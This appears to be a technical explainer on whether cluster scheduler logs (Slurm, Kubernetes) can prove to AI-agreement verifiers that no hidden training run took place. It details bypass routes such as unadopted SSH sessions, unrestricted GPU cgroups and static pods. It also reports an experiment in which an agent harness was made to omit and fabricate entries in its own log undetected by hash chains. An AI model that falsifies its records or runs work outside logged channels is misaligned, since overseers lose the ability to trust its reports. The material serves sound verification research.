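# Cluster scheduler and job accounting logs as evidence of every workload run

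## What a scheduler records and what the records are asked to prove

A cluster scheduler is software that queues work for a shared group of computers and assigns it to particular machines. It usually works alongside an accounting system, which records who ran each piece of work, when, on which machines and with how much hardware. Universities and companies have long used these records to share out machines and send bills. People who study agreements on AI now see them as a possible way to show that a cluster has not been used for a large training run. If the records cover everything the cluster ran and include no such run, then none took place there.

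### Nodes, queues and allocations

A cluster for training AI models consists of servers, called nodes, joined by a fast network. Each node usually holds several accelerators, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in training. People in the field call them GPUs, after the graphics chips they descend from, and often use the word for any accelerator.

Training a large model can occupy thousands of GPUs for weeks, and demand for GPUs on a busy cluster exceeds supply, so a scheduler assigns machines instead of letting users choose them. A user submits a job, which is a request for certain resources for a certain time, and the job waits in a queue until the scheduler finds room for it. The scheduler then grants an allocation, which is a set number of GPUs on named nodes for a set time.

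*Frequently Asked Questions*, written by SchedMD, the company that develops the scheduler Slurm, states, "A Slurm job is just a resource allocation." The accounts track this allocation rather than the workload, which is what the user computes inside it. Their natural unit is the GPU-hour, meaning one GPU reserved for one hour. A job that holds eight GPUs for ten hours counts as 80 allocated GPU-hours, even if the program spent half that time waiting for data.

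### One job through Slurm

Slurm runs most of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, so it is the obvious scheduler to examine closely. SchedMD describes three relevant background programs. The controller, slurmctld, runs centrally and decides who gets which resources. The second, slurmd, runs on every node, waits for work and executes it. The third, slurmdbd, is optional and passes accounting records to a database.

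On 29 November 2025, a user of the University of Cape Town's cluster requested one L40S (an Nvidia data-centre GPU), 12 CPUs and about 120 GB of memory for at most 40 hours. UCT HPC's *JOB DETAILS FOR JOB 387629* (2025) shows the scheduler's record of that job in snapshots taken about 30 seconds apart. SchedMD's *Job Launch Design Guide* explains how the scheduler launches such a job.

1. The user submits a script. The submission command sends slurmctld the request along with the user's numeric identity. Plug-ins installed by the site may rewrite the request, and slurmctld then checks that this user may ask for these things. If the job has the highest priority of those that could run, slurmctld tries to pick nodes at once; otherwise it puts the job in the queue. Either way the user gets a job number back almost immediately. The Cape Town job went in at 15:39:27 and waited six and a half hours.

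2. When the job's turn comes, a helper program called slurmstepd starts the user's script on the first node of the allocation. A script that needs several nodes asks slurmctld for a "step", a set of tasks within the job, and receives a digitally signed credential naming the resources the step may use. The slurmd on the first node checks the signature and forwards the request to the other nodes, where each slurmd starts its own slurmstepd. That helper groups the step's processes so that Slurm can track them, switches to the user's identity and launches the program. The controller takes no direct part in the launch, which keeps the load on it down.

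3. The job ends when the program finishes, the user cancels it or the time runs out. To stop a job early, slurmctld notifies the nodes, and each slurmd asks the processes to quit, waits, kills any that remain, runs a clean-up program and reports back. The Cape Town job finished by itself at 09:03:56 the next morning. A snapshot from 24 seconds earlier still gave its end time as 14:09:57 on 1 December, which is simply the start time plus 40 hours. The end time of a running job is a forecast.

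4. If the operator has turned accounting on, slurmctld generates one record for the job as a whole and one for each step, and sends them to slurmdbd, which writes them to a MySQL or MariaDB database.

The scheduler's accounting database may be the only full history a cluster has. *Design and Operation of a Federated GPU Cluster for Digital Humanities* (2026) describes a working GPU cluster where the Slurm database is the authoritative record of job history and the platform's other software keeps no second copy.

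Administrators read the records back with a command called sacct. Its manual page, SchedMD's *sacct*, lists more than 100 fields. These are the ones that matter most for reconstructing what a cluster did, with the values from the Cape Town job:

| Field | What it holds | Job 387629 |
|---|---|---|
| JobID | Number of the job or step | 387629 |
| User, Account | Who ran it, and the account it ran under | one user; "l40sfree" |
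| Partition | The group of nodes, or queue, it ran in | l40s |
| Submit, Start, End | Times of submission, start and finish | 29 Nov 15:39:27; 29 Nov 22:09:57; 30 Nov 09:03:56 |
| Timelimit, Elapsed | Longest permitted run and actual run | 40 h; 10 h 53 min 59 s |
| NodeList | Nodes it ran on | srvrocgpu015 |
| AllocTRES | Resources the scheduler allocated | 12 CPUs, 120,000 MB of memory, 1 L40S GPU |
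| State, ExitCode | How it ended | completed; 0:0 (no error) |
| WorkDir | Directory it ran from | a folder named "OneTrainer" |

Many of the remaining fields record processor time, memory use and disk traffic, which a plug-in measures while the job runs. Amazon Web Services (AWS) gives customers of its managed Slurm service much the same core fields, plus the identifier and type of each rented machine.

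The who, when and where in this table come from the controller's records. Slurm creates the record because somebody made a request and the controller granted it, not in response to GPU activity.

### The Kubernetes counterpart

Slurm comes from supercomputing. In the cloud the usual choice is Kubernetes, which *AI Factories* (2025) describes as the de facto standard for deploying and managing AI workloads. Its parts correspond roughly to Slurm's. According to Kubernetes' *Cluster Architecture*, an API server receives requests, a scheduler picks a node for each new "pod" (a set of packaged programs that run together), and an agent on the node, the kubelet, makes sure those programs are running. None of the core components listed there does the job of slurmdbd.

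The closest Kubernetes equivalents to a job accounting log are its audit log and its events. The API server can write an audit log, which lists requests in chronological order with who made them and when. A policy file determines which requests are logged and in how much detail, and Kubernetes' *Auditing* notes that without such a file the server logs nothing. Events are short notices that something in the cluster changed state. Kubernetes keeps them only for a limited time, and Kubernetes' *Events* advises treating them as "informative, best-effort, supplemental data".

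These records exist to help administrators run and secure a cluster, not to serve as a ledger of GPU-hours for billing, let alone for proof. An operator who wants a ledger has to add one. *The AI_INFN Platform* (2025) describes an example from a GPU platform for Italy's nuclear physics institute, which has a separate monitoring and accounting system built from general-purpose tools that collect processor, memory and GPU readings.

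### Why operators keep accounts, and why outsiders want them

Operators keep accounts for three everyday purposes: rationing, billing and planning. SchedMD's *Accounting and Resource Limits* shows how a site can arrange its users into a tree of accounts (physics and chemistry under science, for example), cap what each may consume, and turn away anyone not in the database. A stricter setting starts a job only if it can finish within what remains of the cap. For billing, the AWS records include a billing figure and an account name such as "finance". For planning, the accounting database can produce usage reports for any period, so a manager can see whether the cluster is full and who is filling it.

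None of this needs perfect records. A university that loses one entry in a hundred undercharges a few departments, which does little harm. More importantly, the operator keeps these records for its own use. Some users may want to dodge a quota, but the operator has no reason to deceive itself about what its machines did.

That changes when the reader is a verifier, an outside party such as a regulator or a foreign government that has to decide whether to believe the operator. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the verifier two tasks: checking that the declared uses of large-scale computing are what the operator claims, and checking that there are no undeclared uses. The second task requires accounting for the use of every known data centre and establishing that no data centre is hidden.

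Verifying how known data centres are used is called "compute accounting". Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe it for an agreement that bans training runs above a certain amount of computation, a measure that some laws already use. The operator keeps a registry of what its chips did, and the verifier gets some means of checking the entries. The operator then argues that the remaining unverified chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) similarly states that a developer can show it never trained a model above some threshold by having all its workloads verified. The developer must also show that none of them contributed to such a run and that together they add up to the full capacity of its data centres.

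Neither proposal takes the operator's registry on trust. Scher and Thiergart would have a verifier re-run parts of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust, among other checks, and the other proposal relies on secure hardware attached to the chips. Most of that machinery does not exist yet, but many clusters already have a job database, which raises the question of how much the existing records could prove. The difficulty is that the operator keeps them. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) starts from the requirement that a verifier can detect large training runs without trusting the operator, and a database on the operator's own server does not meet that requirement by itself.

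### The claim, in numbers

Take an invented cluster of 1,000 GPUs over 30 days. Its capacity is 1,000 × 24 × 30 = 720,000 GPU-hours. The operator gives a verifier the month's log, which breaks down like this:

| State according to the log | GPU-hours | Share of capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Allocated to jobs | 612,000 | 85% |
| Under repair | 36,000 | 5% |
| Idle | 72,000 | 10% |
| Total | 720,000 | 100% |

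With the log comes a declaration: these records show everything that ran, and no undeclared training run is among them.

The total is right to the hour, but the three lines rest on different kinds of evidence. The 612,000 allocated GPU-hours are backed by job records, each with an owner, a start and an end. The 72,000 idle GPU-hours are inferred from the absence of such records, so "idle" means only that the scheduler had not allocated those GPUs to anyone. The evidence for the repair line is not much stronger. SchedMD's *Quick Start User Guide* shows the status of a small example cluster with 15 nodes, of which three are allocated, seven are idle and five are "down" and marked as not responding. A node that does not respond to the controller could be broken, switched off or busy with something else.

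A dishonest operator could hide a substantial amount of computing by recording it as idle or repair time. In the invented cluster, the 72,000 idle GPU-hours equal 100 GPUs running all month, and the repair hours equal another 50. The operator could also list a training run under another name in the allocated hours.

So the declaration holds only if five things are true.

1. All work passes through the scheduler. If someone can start a program on a node by another route, the GPUs are busy and the log has them idle.

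2. Every job leaves a record. Slurm can schedule jobs perfectly well with accounting turned off, so the one does not guarantee the other.

3. The records survive unaltered from the moment Slurm writes them until the verifier reads them, with nothing deleted, edited or lost by accident along the way.

4. The records describe the work truly. Suppose one entry covers 400 GPUs for 20 days and carries the name of a weather simulation. That is 192,000 GPU-hours, nearly a third of everything allocated, and the verifier needs a reason to think it was about the weather.

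5. The verifier knows the cluster's full capacity. The whole calculation starts from 720,000. If the operator really has 1,100 GPUs and declares 1,000, another 72,000 GPU-hours exist that appear on no line of the table, and the total still comes out right.

The log cannot show whether the fifth condition holds, because that depends on knowing where all the chips are, and a scheduler has no records of machines that were never connected to it. Baker and colleagues treat this problem of hidden data centres as a separate goal.

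## Why an unaltered log can still be incomplete

Even if the verifier of the 1,000-GPU cluster establishes that nobody has altered any job record since Slurm wrote it, the operator's declaration could still be false, because a workload may have run without producing a record.

### Integrity, completeness and accuracy

People who call a log reliable may have any of three properties in mind.

| Property | It holds if | A failure in the 1,000-GPU cluster |
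|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Nobody has changed or removed an entry since the system wrote it | A job holds 100 GPUs for a week and Slurm records its 16,800 GPU-hours. An administrator deletes the entry before the verifier arrives. |
| Completeness | Every workload that ran has an entry | An engineer logs in to idle nodes directly and trains a model on 100 GPUs all month. The run takes 72,000 GPU-hours and Slurm never writes an entry. |
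| Accuracy | Each entry describes its job truly | The entry for 400 GPUs over 20 days carries the name of a weather simulation. The job was a training run. |

The deletion also leaves the log incomplete, but it altered existing records, so a verifier with an earlier copy could notice it. The engineer's run left the log exactly as Slurm wrote it, so the log passes any integrity test even though it doesn't account for a tenth of the cluster's capacity.

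Completeness also depends on what the log is meant to cover. The declaration is about workloads, and Slurm's database may record every job yet still miss many workloads.

Auditors of company accounts use "integrity" more broadly than security engineers usually do. AUASB's *Auditing Standard ASA 315 Identifying and Assessing the Risks of Material Misstatement* (2020), the Australian edition of the international standard ISA 315, matches it in substance and defines the integrity of information as its completeness, accuracy and validity together. Security engineers usually mean only that nobody has altered the data, which is the sense in the table. An operator who certifies a log's "integrity" could therefore be claiming that it is complete, accurate and valid, or only that nobody has altered it.

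### Recorded events and unrecorded ones

ISA 315 separates two claims a company makes about its transactions. Occurrence means that the recorded events happened, and completeness means that the books contain every event that belongs in them. A shop has an occurrence problem if it invents sales and a completeness problem if it pockets cash without ringing it up.

Auditors test occurrence and completeness in opposite directions, as ACCA, a professional body for accountants, explains to its exam candidates. To test occurrence, the auditor picks a sale from the ledger and traces it back to the customer's order and the dispatch note. To test completeness, the auditor starts with the orders and looks for each one in the ledger. Starting from the ledger would not reveal a missing sale, because the ledger has no entry for it.

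A verifier can test whether a logged job ran by asking for its outputs. Scher and Thiergart's proposal to re-run parts of the declared work also starts from the list of declared jobs. To test whether the log is complete, the verifier has to start from evidence outside it, such as a record that a GPU was busy at 3 a.m. on day 12, and look for the job that explains it. The verifier can't do this if the operator hands over only the log.

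### What Zhao and colleagues prove

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) proves this point for AI agents, programs in which a language model takes actions such as sending email. Its example is a firm that says a person approves every external email its agent sends.

They call a claim auditable when it specifies four things in advance: the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for deciding. "Our agent is safe" does not meet this standard, and the declaration for the invented cluster would also need some rewriting. An auditable version might be "Every workload on these 1,000 GPUs during these 30 days has an entry in the job log," to be checked against the Slurm database and a named record written by someone other than the operator. The parties would also have to agree beforehand what counts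 as a mismatch.

An auditor can then reach one of three verdicts:

- **Contradicted**: the records establish that at least one action within the claim's scope broke the policy.
- **Supported**: there is evidence that the records captured every action in scope, and each of those actions complied.
- **Undecidable**: neither of the above, in which case the auditor names the record that is missing.

In a hypothetical case, an agent's signed log passes verification and lists three emails with attachments. The mail gateway, a separate system that every external email must pass through, delivered four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log may have dropped an entry, or a person may have used the same account. The verdict on that email is undecidable until another record shows which of these happened.

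The proof assumes that the audited party writes its own records, may sign them, and can leave out an action but never invents one. It also assumes that independent writers, such as a gateway run by another team, accurately record whatever passes through them, and that the audited party cannot alter those records. A decision rule is "sound" if it never returns "supported" for a false claim or "contradicted" for a true one.

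1. Take two possible histories that leave exactly the same records, where the claim is true in one and false in the other. A rule that reads only the records must return the same verdict for both. "Supported" would be wrong in one history and "contradicted" would be wrong in the other, so a sound rule returns "undecidable".

2. Suppose it is always possible to add a violation to the history without changing the independent records. Then every history in which the claim is true has a twin in which the audited party commits a violation and leaves it out of its log. The records are the same in both, so by step 1 no sound rule can ever return "supported".

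3. Now add signatures, hash chains (which link each entry to the one before, so that later edits show) and checkpoints deposited with an outsider. All of these protect the entries that the audited party submits. The omitted action is not among them, so everything still verifies in both histories, and step 2 applies as before.

The argument depends on the supposition in step 2 that no independent record would have shown the extra action. If one would have, the two histories could be told apart and the argument would not apply. The premise that the audited party never invents actions is generous, since a real operator could pad its log with sham jobs. But dropping it only adds more histories that fit the same records, which makes support harder to establish, so the negative result still holds.

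Soundness, however, allows no errors. Zhao and colleagues deliberately set aside sampling and materiality (how large an error has to be before it matters), although working auditors depend on both. A verifier who cares only about very large training runs can tolerate small gaps in the log.

### Two clusters with the same log

Zhao and colleagues write about agents, so what follows is an application of their argument rather than a result of theirs.

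Two hypothetical copies of the 1,000-GPU cluster, A and B, run the same declared jobs on the same nodes at the same times. The jobs take 612,000 GPU-hours on each cluster. Cluster A's 72,000 idle GPU-hours really are idle. On Cluster B, an engineer also trains a model on nodes that the scheduler has not allocated, without going through Slurm. Both operators sign their logs and deposit a checkpoint with the verifier every evening.

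Clusters A and B have identical logs, both signatures are valid, and every checkpoint matches. The declaration is true of cluster A but false of cluster B, yet a verifier who has only the logs must give both operators the same answer.

A clean log should make the verifier more confident only to the extent that an operator hiding a job would have left traces of it in the log. Suppose the verifier starts with a 10% suspicion that a hidden job ran. If an operator with a hidden job would always manage to produce a clean log, seeing one leaves the suspicion at 10%. If half of such operators would leave some trace, a clean log lowers the suspicion to about 5% (0.05 ÷ 0.95). Better signatures would not change either figure if the hidden job never had an entry.

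Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar problem. The IAEA, the international agency that checks states' declarations of nuclear material, acknowledges that the system it had developed by the early 1990s had limited ability to check whether those declarations were complete. After the 1991 Gulf War, it emerged that Iraq had been running a large covert weapons programme. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995), a report for the US Congress, notes that part of the programme lay close to the open research that the agency was safeguarding. Arms Control Association's *The IAEA’s State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences* says that inspectors then had to verify that a state's declaration was complete as well as correct. The same distinction applies to job logs.

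### One missing run is enough

A single run missing from the log refutes the declaration, however good the rest of the log is. For example, the verifier might prove that a training run took place on a certain node on day 12 when the log has no entry for it.

A cluster's verifier has an easier task than the email agent's auditor in one respect. To show that an email lacked approval, the auditor needs a complete log of approvals. In another of Zhao and colleagues' constructed cases, a storage migration destroys part of that log, so the auditor cannot reach a verdict on the email. The cluster's verifier only has to show that the run is missing from the list that the operator handed over as complete. The hard part is proving that the run happened, because an unexplained rise in power use could come from a training run or from a technician testing repaired GPUs.

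Evidence in the operator's favour does not build up in the same way. The verifier could re-run every listed job, find that all 612,000 GPU-hours match their descriptions, and still know nothing about the 108,000 GPU-hours that the log records as idle or under repair.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes compute accounting that can rule out unlogged workloads by showing that verified jobs used all the available capacity. This requires evidence from outside the job log, both for the total capacity and for the computing power each job actually used.

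### An experiment with a self-kept log

Zhao and colleagues cite an experiment that compares a log of this kind with an outside record. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied harnesses, the programs that run AI agents. A harness passes messages between the model and its tools and also records what happened, much as a cluster operator's software both runs the jobs and keeps the accounts.

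The team added a hash chain to the record kept by a harness called aider, then made aider falsify that record as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain still verified in all 28 runs.

A separate process, outside the harness's control, kept a second log of the traffic between harness and model, every program started and every file changed. The researchers found all 28 falsehoods by comparing this log with the harness's record. They classed events that appeared only in the second log as omissions and events that appeared only in the harness's record as fabrications.

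The hash chain was bound to fail because the harness computed it over entries that were already false. The later tests are more informative about the ledger. In one, the team set every comparison rule before the runs began and used another company's model. The comparison detected 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of the 84 unaltered records.

It also showed that SWE-agent, a widely used harness that the team ran exactly as released, had dropped some of the model's tool calls from its records in 19 of 28 runs. Nobody had planted this fault, and each of those records looked complete and orderly, so a log can be badly incomplete without anyone intending it.

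Reading the records closely was a poor substitute for checking them against the ledger. Dai and colleagues asked two AI models whether aider's records were faithful accounts, and neither could tell records with a missing reply from honest ones. The first model judged 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply to be unfaithful, along with 5 of 13 honest records. The second judged 8 of the 14 to be unfaithful, along with 11 of 14 honest records.

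These tasks were small and took at most seven minutes each, far less than a month-long run on a cluster. A more serious difference is that Dai and colleagues distrust the harness and assume that the operator who runs the ledger is honest, whereas in the cluster the operator is the suspect. They do address this case by comparing the ledger with the model provider's own copies of the calls, and all 708 copies they retrieved matched byte for byte. They concede that without such an outside copy, the ledger is only a consistency check under the operator's control.

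### A gate or a second record

There are two ways to let the verifier tell clusters A and B apart. One is a gate, a component that every workload must pass through to reach a GPU and that writes a log entry each time. The engineer in cluster B could not then start the run without leaving a record.

Another way to detect a hidden workload is to have someone else keep a second record of something the workload cannot avoid changing. One candidate is the electric current that a GPU draws, which *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) checks against declared workloads. Such a record has to cover all the GPUs all the time. If it covers only 900 of the 1,000, the engineer can run the hidden workload on the other 100, and the two-cluster argument still applies.

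In Zhao and colleagues' example, every email has to pass through the mail gateway, and a different team keeps the gateway's log. But even if every workload had to pass through a cluster scheduler, the operator would still run the scheduler and hold its records.

When financial auditors have no second record to check against, they sometimes rely on the controls over how transactions are recorded. AUASB gives the example of a telephone company, whose calls leave nothing for an auditor to observe afterwards. Auditors therefore mostly test the controls that capture each call and pass it to the billing system. Much the same is true of GPU-hours, but the comparison is only partly reassuring. A telephone company normally wants to bill for every call, while an operator with a hidden training run wants to keep that run out of the log.

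### Is a scheduler such a gate?

Since the early 1970s, computer security has had a standard for access controls called the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt to use a protected resource against a list of what each user or program may do. It must always be invoked, be tamper-proof, and be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. These requirements still appear in the US government's catalogue of security controls, as CSF Tools' *AC-25* shows, and schedulers do poorly on all three.

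Slurm decides who gets which node, but the node's operating system will run programs for anyone who can log in, so an unaltered Slurm log can miss programs started that way. SchedMD's *pam_slurm_adopt* describes an add-on that rejects remote logins from users with no job on the node and attaches permitted logins to a job so that Slurm can account for them. The site has to install and configure it. On the managed Slurm service of CoreWeave, which rents out GPU clusters, nodes accept remote logins until the customer sets up the add-on.

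Kubernetes also has a gap. According to Kubernetes' *Static Pods* (2026), the agent on a node can run certain pods directly, without the central API server managing them. The agent automatically tries to post a matching entry on the server so that these pods are visible there, but the pods do not need the server's approval to run.

SchedMD's login module always admits the root user, who has full administrative control of the machine, before checking Slurm's configuration. Depending on the order of the login rules, other administrators can skip the module entirely. This design is sensible for a system meant to control users, since somebody has to be able to repair a node when Slurm is broken. But the verifier is worried about the operator, who holds the root account, and so would need a login gate that the machine's owner can't tamper with or bypass.

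**Small enough to verify.** Open Hub's *Slurm Workload Manager* lists a September 2025 automated scan of 551,384 lines of Slurm's code, with 255 defects outstanding. seL4 is an operating-system kernel whose developers proved mathematically that its code is correct. It had 8,700 lines of C when they first completed the proof in 2009, according to Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics*. The proof covered 7,500 of those lines and was itself 200,000 lines long. At the same ratio, a proof for all of Slurm would run to about 15 million lines.

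A gate could be much smaller than Slurm, because much of Slurm's code handles priorities, queues and reports. The most important step is when the program on each node checks a job's signed credential before starting it, and a designer could build the gate around that check. But the gate would still have to be the only way to reach the GPU, and on an ordinary node root can start a program without going through Slurm.

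## Work started on a node without the scheduler

Most people with an account on a cluster are researchers and engineers who submit jobs and do not have root access. The operator's configuration of each node determines whether they can also use its GPUs without submitting a job.

### Why a node runs work that Slurm never started

A node's operating system runs programs for anyone who can log in, but Slurm accounts only for processes that its own software launched or later adopted into a job. Users usually log in through SSH, the standard tool for opening a command line on another machine. A node's SSH server runs independently of Slurm, so a program started from an SSH session belongs to no job unless something places it in one. HPC Wiki's *SSH to Compute Nodes (Admin Guide)*, hosted by RWTH Aachen University, notes that Slurm still marks the hardware used by such a program as idle and may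 assign it to someone else's job.

This makes it hard for an ordinary user to sustain a large hidden run on a busy cluster. In the hypothetical 1,000-GPU cluster, a user who took 100 idle GPUs for a month would need Slurm to assign no jobs to those GPUs the whole time. Otherwise, other people's jobs would be assigned to them and slow down or crash, and somebody would complain. On a half-empty cluster, the hidden run might never collide with another job.

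CoreWeave's managed Slurm service, SUNK (Slurm on Kubernetes), has this gap by default in version 8.0 and later. Until the customer adds a login rule, any user whose SSH key is on the system can log in to any compute node and start work that escapes resource accounting, according to a page last modified on 2 December 2026. CoreWeave tells customers to add the rule on every cluster where users hold such keys. The page gives no figure for how many customers keep the default.

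In *Connect to the Slurm login node*, CoreWeave also asks users to SSH to a compute node only for debugging or inspecting a job they already hold. It warns that other use can disturb running jobs and cause nodes to "drain", meaning Slurm stops sending them work. A drained node is out of service, so an unlogged run could be counted as "under repair" instead of "idle" in the invented cluster's table.

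### Control groups

Slurm uses control groups to tie processes to jobs. Control groups are a Linux kernel feature that sorts processes into a hierarchy and sets limits for each group. A new process starts in its parent's group, so a job's group normally contains every process the job starts.

Slurm has separate plug-ins that use control groups. One tracks a job's processes so that Slurm can stop them all, one limits the resources they can use, and one collects statistics. SchedMD's *Control Group in Slurm* describes the second as the only one that can ensure a job stays within its allocation. This plug-in can restrict a job to specific processor cores and GPUs and a set amount of memory.

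The setting that limits a job to its allocated devices, including GPUs, is off by default according to SchedMD's *cgroup.conf* (version generated on 24 November 2026), although the sample configuration on the same page turns it on. With the setting off, control groups do not stop a job that requested one GPU on an eight-GPU node from using the other seven. If the job ran on all eight for ten hours, the log would show 10 allocated GPU-hours for 80 GPU-hours of use. The user could do this from an ordinary job, without SSH.

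Some sites misconfigure GPU limits. In *Issue with Enforcing GPU Usage Limits in Slurm*, a thread on the Slurm users' mailing list, an administrator reports that a GPU limit has no effect. Another administrator, Chris Samuel, suggests using control groups to restrict access to devices. The first administrator then posts a revised control-group file that restricts cores and memory but has no line for devices.

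### How the login rule works

The rule that CoreWeave recommends is SchedMD's add-on pam_slurm_adopt. PAM is the Linux system of login modules, a chain of checks that a connection goes through before the user gets a command line. CoreWeave distinguishes authentication, which establishes who the user is, from authorisation, which decides whether that user may enter this node. The SSH key takes care of authentication and pam_slurm_adopt of authorisation. It works like this:

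1. When a job starts, Slurm creates an extra "external" step for it on each of its nodes, with its own control group. The step exists to receive processes that Slurm did not launch.

2. The user connects by SSH, and the node checks the key. The connection then goes through the other login modules, with pam_slurm_adopt last.

3. The module looks for jobs that this user has on this node. If there are none, it refuses the connection with an error message, even though the key is valid.

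4. If the user has several jobs there, the module tries to work out which one the connection came from by querying the machine at the other end. When that fails, which is likely for connections from a login node, it picks the newest job by default. A site can choose to refuse the connection instead, or to let it through without adopting it.

5. The module moves the session into the external step's control group. Whatever the user starts from there is subject to the job's limits and counts towards its recorded use. When the job ends, Slurm kills the session along with everything else in the job.

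The choice in step 4 matters to a verifier because if a site lets unmatched sessions through without adoption, job accounting does not cover what people do in them, although only people who have a job on the node are admitted.

An adopted session adds no GPU-hours to the log because Slurm has already charged the allocation to the job. The record also contains little information about what the session did, but that is equally true of [any program inside a permitted job].

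### Where the rule fails

The rule works only if Slurm creates the external step and the plug-ins for tracking and limiting processes are active. SchedMD cautions that jobs launched before the operator turned on the external step do not have one. In CoreWeave's product, SUNK, versions 8.1 and later normally turn the step on by default, while 8.0 leaves it to the customer. Releases from 7.6 to the end of the 7 series remove the setting that creates the step if a related setting is empty, even if the customer has added it by hand.

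The login file on a SUNK compute node also does not survive a restart, so the customer has to supply a script that restores the rule each time the node's container starts. If the module's own file is missing, the node skips the rule and lets ordinary users log in without any error. SchedMD suggests the same arrangement for sites that keep Slurm on a shared disk, because otherwise nobody, including whoever has to repair the node, could log in while the disk was unavailable.

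A more persistent problem is a conflict with pam_systemd, a login module from systemd, the software that starts and supervises services on many Linux machines. The module sets up its own session for each login and can move the process out of the groups where Slurm put it. *Work-around for systemd-logind memory cgroup issues*, posted by administrators at Ghent as hpc-ops (2018), shows this happening to an SSH session. Slurm still tracked the session as part of the job and held it to the job's processor cores, but the session was outside the job's groups for memory and devices.

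The device group matters most for GPU accounting. Öhman (2021), in *Extern process isn't putting processes in all cgroups*, reported logging in to a shared node through pam_slurm_adopt and seeing every GPU on it, not just those allocated to the job. Öhman did not report running anything on the extra GPUs, but inferred that the session was unrestricted. The cause was a systemd login service that should have been off. Öhman had mistakenly thought the setup was sound because the restriction on CPU cores was working.

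Ghent proposed a patch that would adopt the session after systemd had finished with it. Felip Moll of SchedMD tested the approach and at first favoured it. He then asked systemd's maintainers, who replied in 2019, "Sorry but this is not and will not be supported." SchedMD still advises disabling the systemd module on compute nodes. One administrator in the discussion had done so for at least two years and found no downside.

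The same problem was still occurring in April 2026, when Fritz Ratnasamy described it on SchedMD's mailing list for Slurm users. The cluster blocked SSH to nodes where the user had no job. Ratnasamy requested an interactive job with 2 GB of memory, opened a second connection to the same node and loaded 4 GB of data without an error. The second connection also stayed open after the job ended. List members blamed the systemd module in several replies, and one suggested that an earlier login module was letting users in before pam_slurm_adopt could act. Samuel replied that SSH sessions do end with the job on a cluster using the add-on.

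Ratnasamy's test involved memory, and a session that uses too much memory does not change the count of GPU-hours. A session that continues after its job ends is more serious, because Slurm then lists the job's GPUs as free and does not record anything still running on them. The person using them would have entered the node legitimately.

Two-factor login can also break adoption. Moll explains that the SSH server may then handle the login checks in a temporary subprocess, so pam_slurm_adopt adopts that subprocess instead of the user's session. Moll asked why sites needed SSH on compute nodes, since Slurm's launch command can open a command line inside a running job. Adam Seishas of Stanford answered that the university's security office requires two-factor login and that users need SSH to reach programs listening on a node's network ports. A site without these needs could turn off SSH on its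 compute nodes and have one less rule to maintain.

### Ways around the Kubernetes scheduler

SUNK runs each Slurm node inside a Kubernetes pod. Kubernetes keeps records of pods, but a user who logs in to an existing pod by SSH doesn't create a new one, so Kubernetes doesn't record the work that Slurm misses.

On a cluster that uses Kubernetes directly, a user normally gets GPUs by requesting a whole number of them in the pod's specification. Kubernetes' *Device Plugins* states that containers cannot share devices requested this way. The Kubernetes documentation also describes several ways to bypass the scheduler or the request.

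Any user who can create pods can usually name a node in the pod's specification. According to Kubernetes' *Assigning Pods to Nodes*, the scheduler then ignores the pod and the agent on the named node tries to run it. If the node lacks the resources, the pod fails. The node-name field is meant for custom schedulers and unusual cases, and using it does little harm to the record because the pod still goes through the central API server.

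**A node's agent can start a pod itself.** These static pods are defined by files in a directory on the node or at a web address, and they mainly run Kubernetes' own central components. They are normally visible on the API server, but if one fails the server's admission checks, the agent runs it without registering it, according to the Kubernetes documentation. Starting a static pod requires write access to the directory or web address, which an ordinary user should not have.

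The Kubernetes agent on each node accepts commands directly over the network, including commands to run programs inside existing containers, and the Kubernetes audit log does not record them. The agent accepts anonymous requests by default, although most providers change that setting. The program that launches containers listens on a local socket, and anyone with access to that socket can start a new container.

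**A container can see GPUs it never requested.** NVIDIA's *Container Device Interface (CDI) and Node Resource Interface (NRI) Plugin Support* explains that monitoring agents and similar tools need access to every GPU on a node without an allocation. They get it through an environment variable, a named setting in the container. NVIDIA recommends that only such tools use the variable, but ordinary containers can have it set by accident. The documentation for version 0.14.0 of NVIDIA's Kubernetes plug-in warned that a container built on the company's images would see all the machine's GPUs if it requested none. Anyscale, which sells a platform for running AI programs, explains that the plug-in restricts what a pod can see only if the pod requests GPUs.

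| Route | What Kubernetes still records | How an operator closes it |
|---|---|---|
| Pod names its own node | The pod, and the request if audit logging covers it | Reject such pods when users submit them |
| Static pod | Usually a matching entry, but none if the pod fails admission checks | Turn the feature off where nodes don't need it; restrict and log access to the files |
| Command sent to the node's agent | The container it runs in, but not the command | Require authentication; restrict access to the network port |
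| Container started through the local socket | No request to the API server | Limit the socket to root; keep it out of users' containers |
| Container sees unrequested GPUs | The pod, with no GPUs requested | Ignore the variable in ordinary containers |

The last fix is already the default in some systems. Bottlerocket, an operating system built to run containers, ignores the variable unless the container has special privileges, according to its documentation page *nvidia-container-runtime*. Since version 25.10 of NVIDIA's software for managing GPUs in Kubernetes, a container that uses the variable must normally also name a particular runtime in its specification. This prevents accidents, but the user writes the specification, so the operator still has to control who may name that runtime.

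By default, NVIDIA's optional newer plug-in grants access to all of a node's GPUs only to pods in the part of the cluster reserved for NVIDIA's own software. Pods anywhere in the cluster can still request one specific GPU through the plug-in, and NVIDIA's example of such a pod contains no ordinary GPU request. An accounting system that adds up ordinary requests would presumably miss that GPU, even though the pod's specification names it.

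### What the operator can claim about ordinary users

An operator who has closed these gaps can claim that, during the month, nobody without administrative rights could run a program on a compute node outside a recorded job or pod, or use a GPU that the scheduler had not allocated to that job or pod. Operators of some university clusters already tell users to expect roughly these restrictions. Harvard FAS Research Computing lets users reach a compute node only while they have a job there. Meso-centres Lyon's *Connecting to nodes* warns that an SSH session counts towards the job's limits and can push the job over them.

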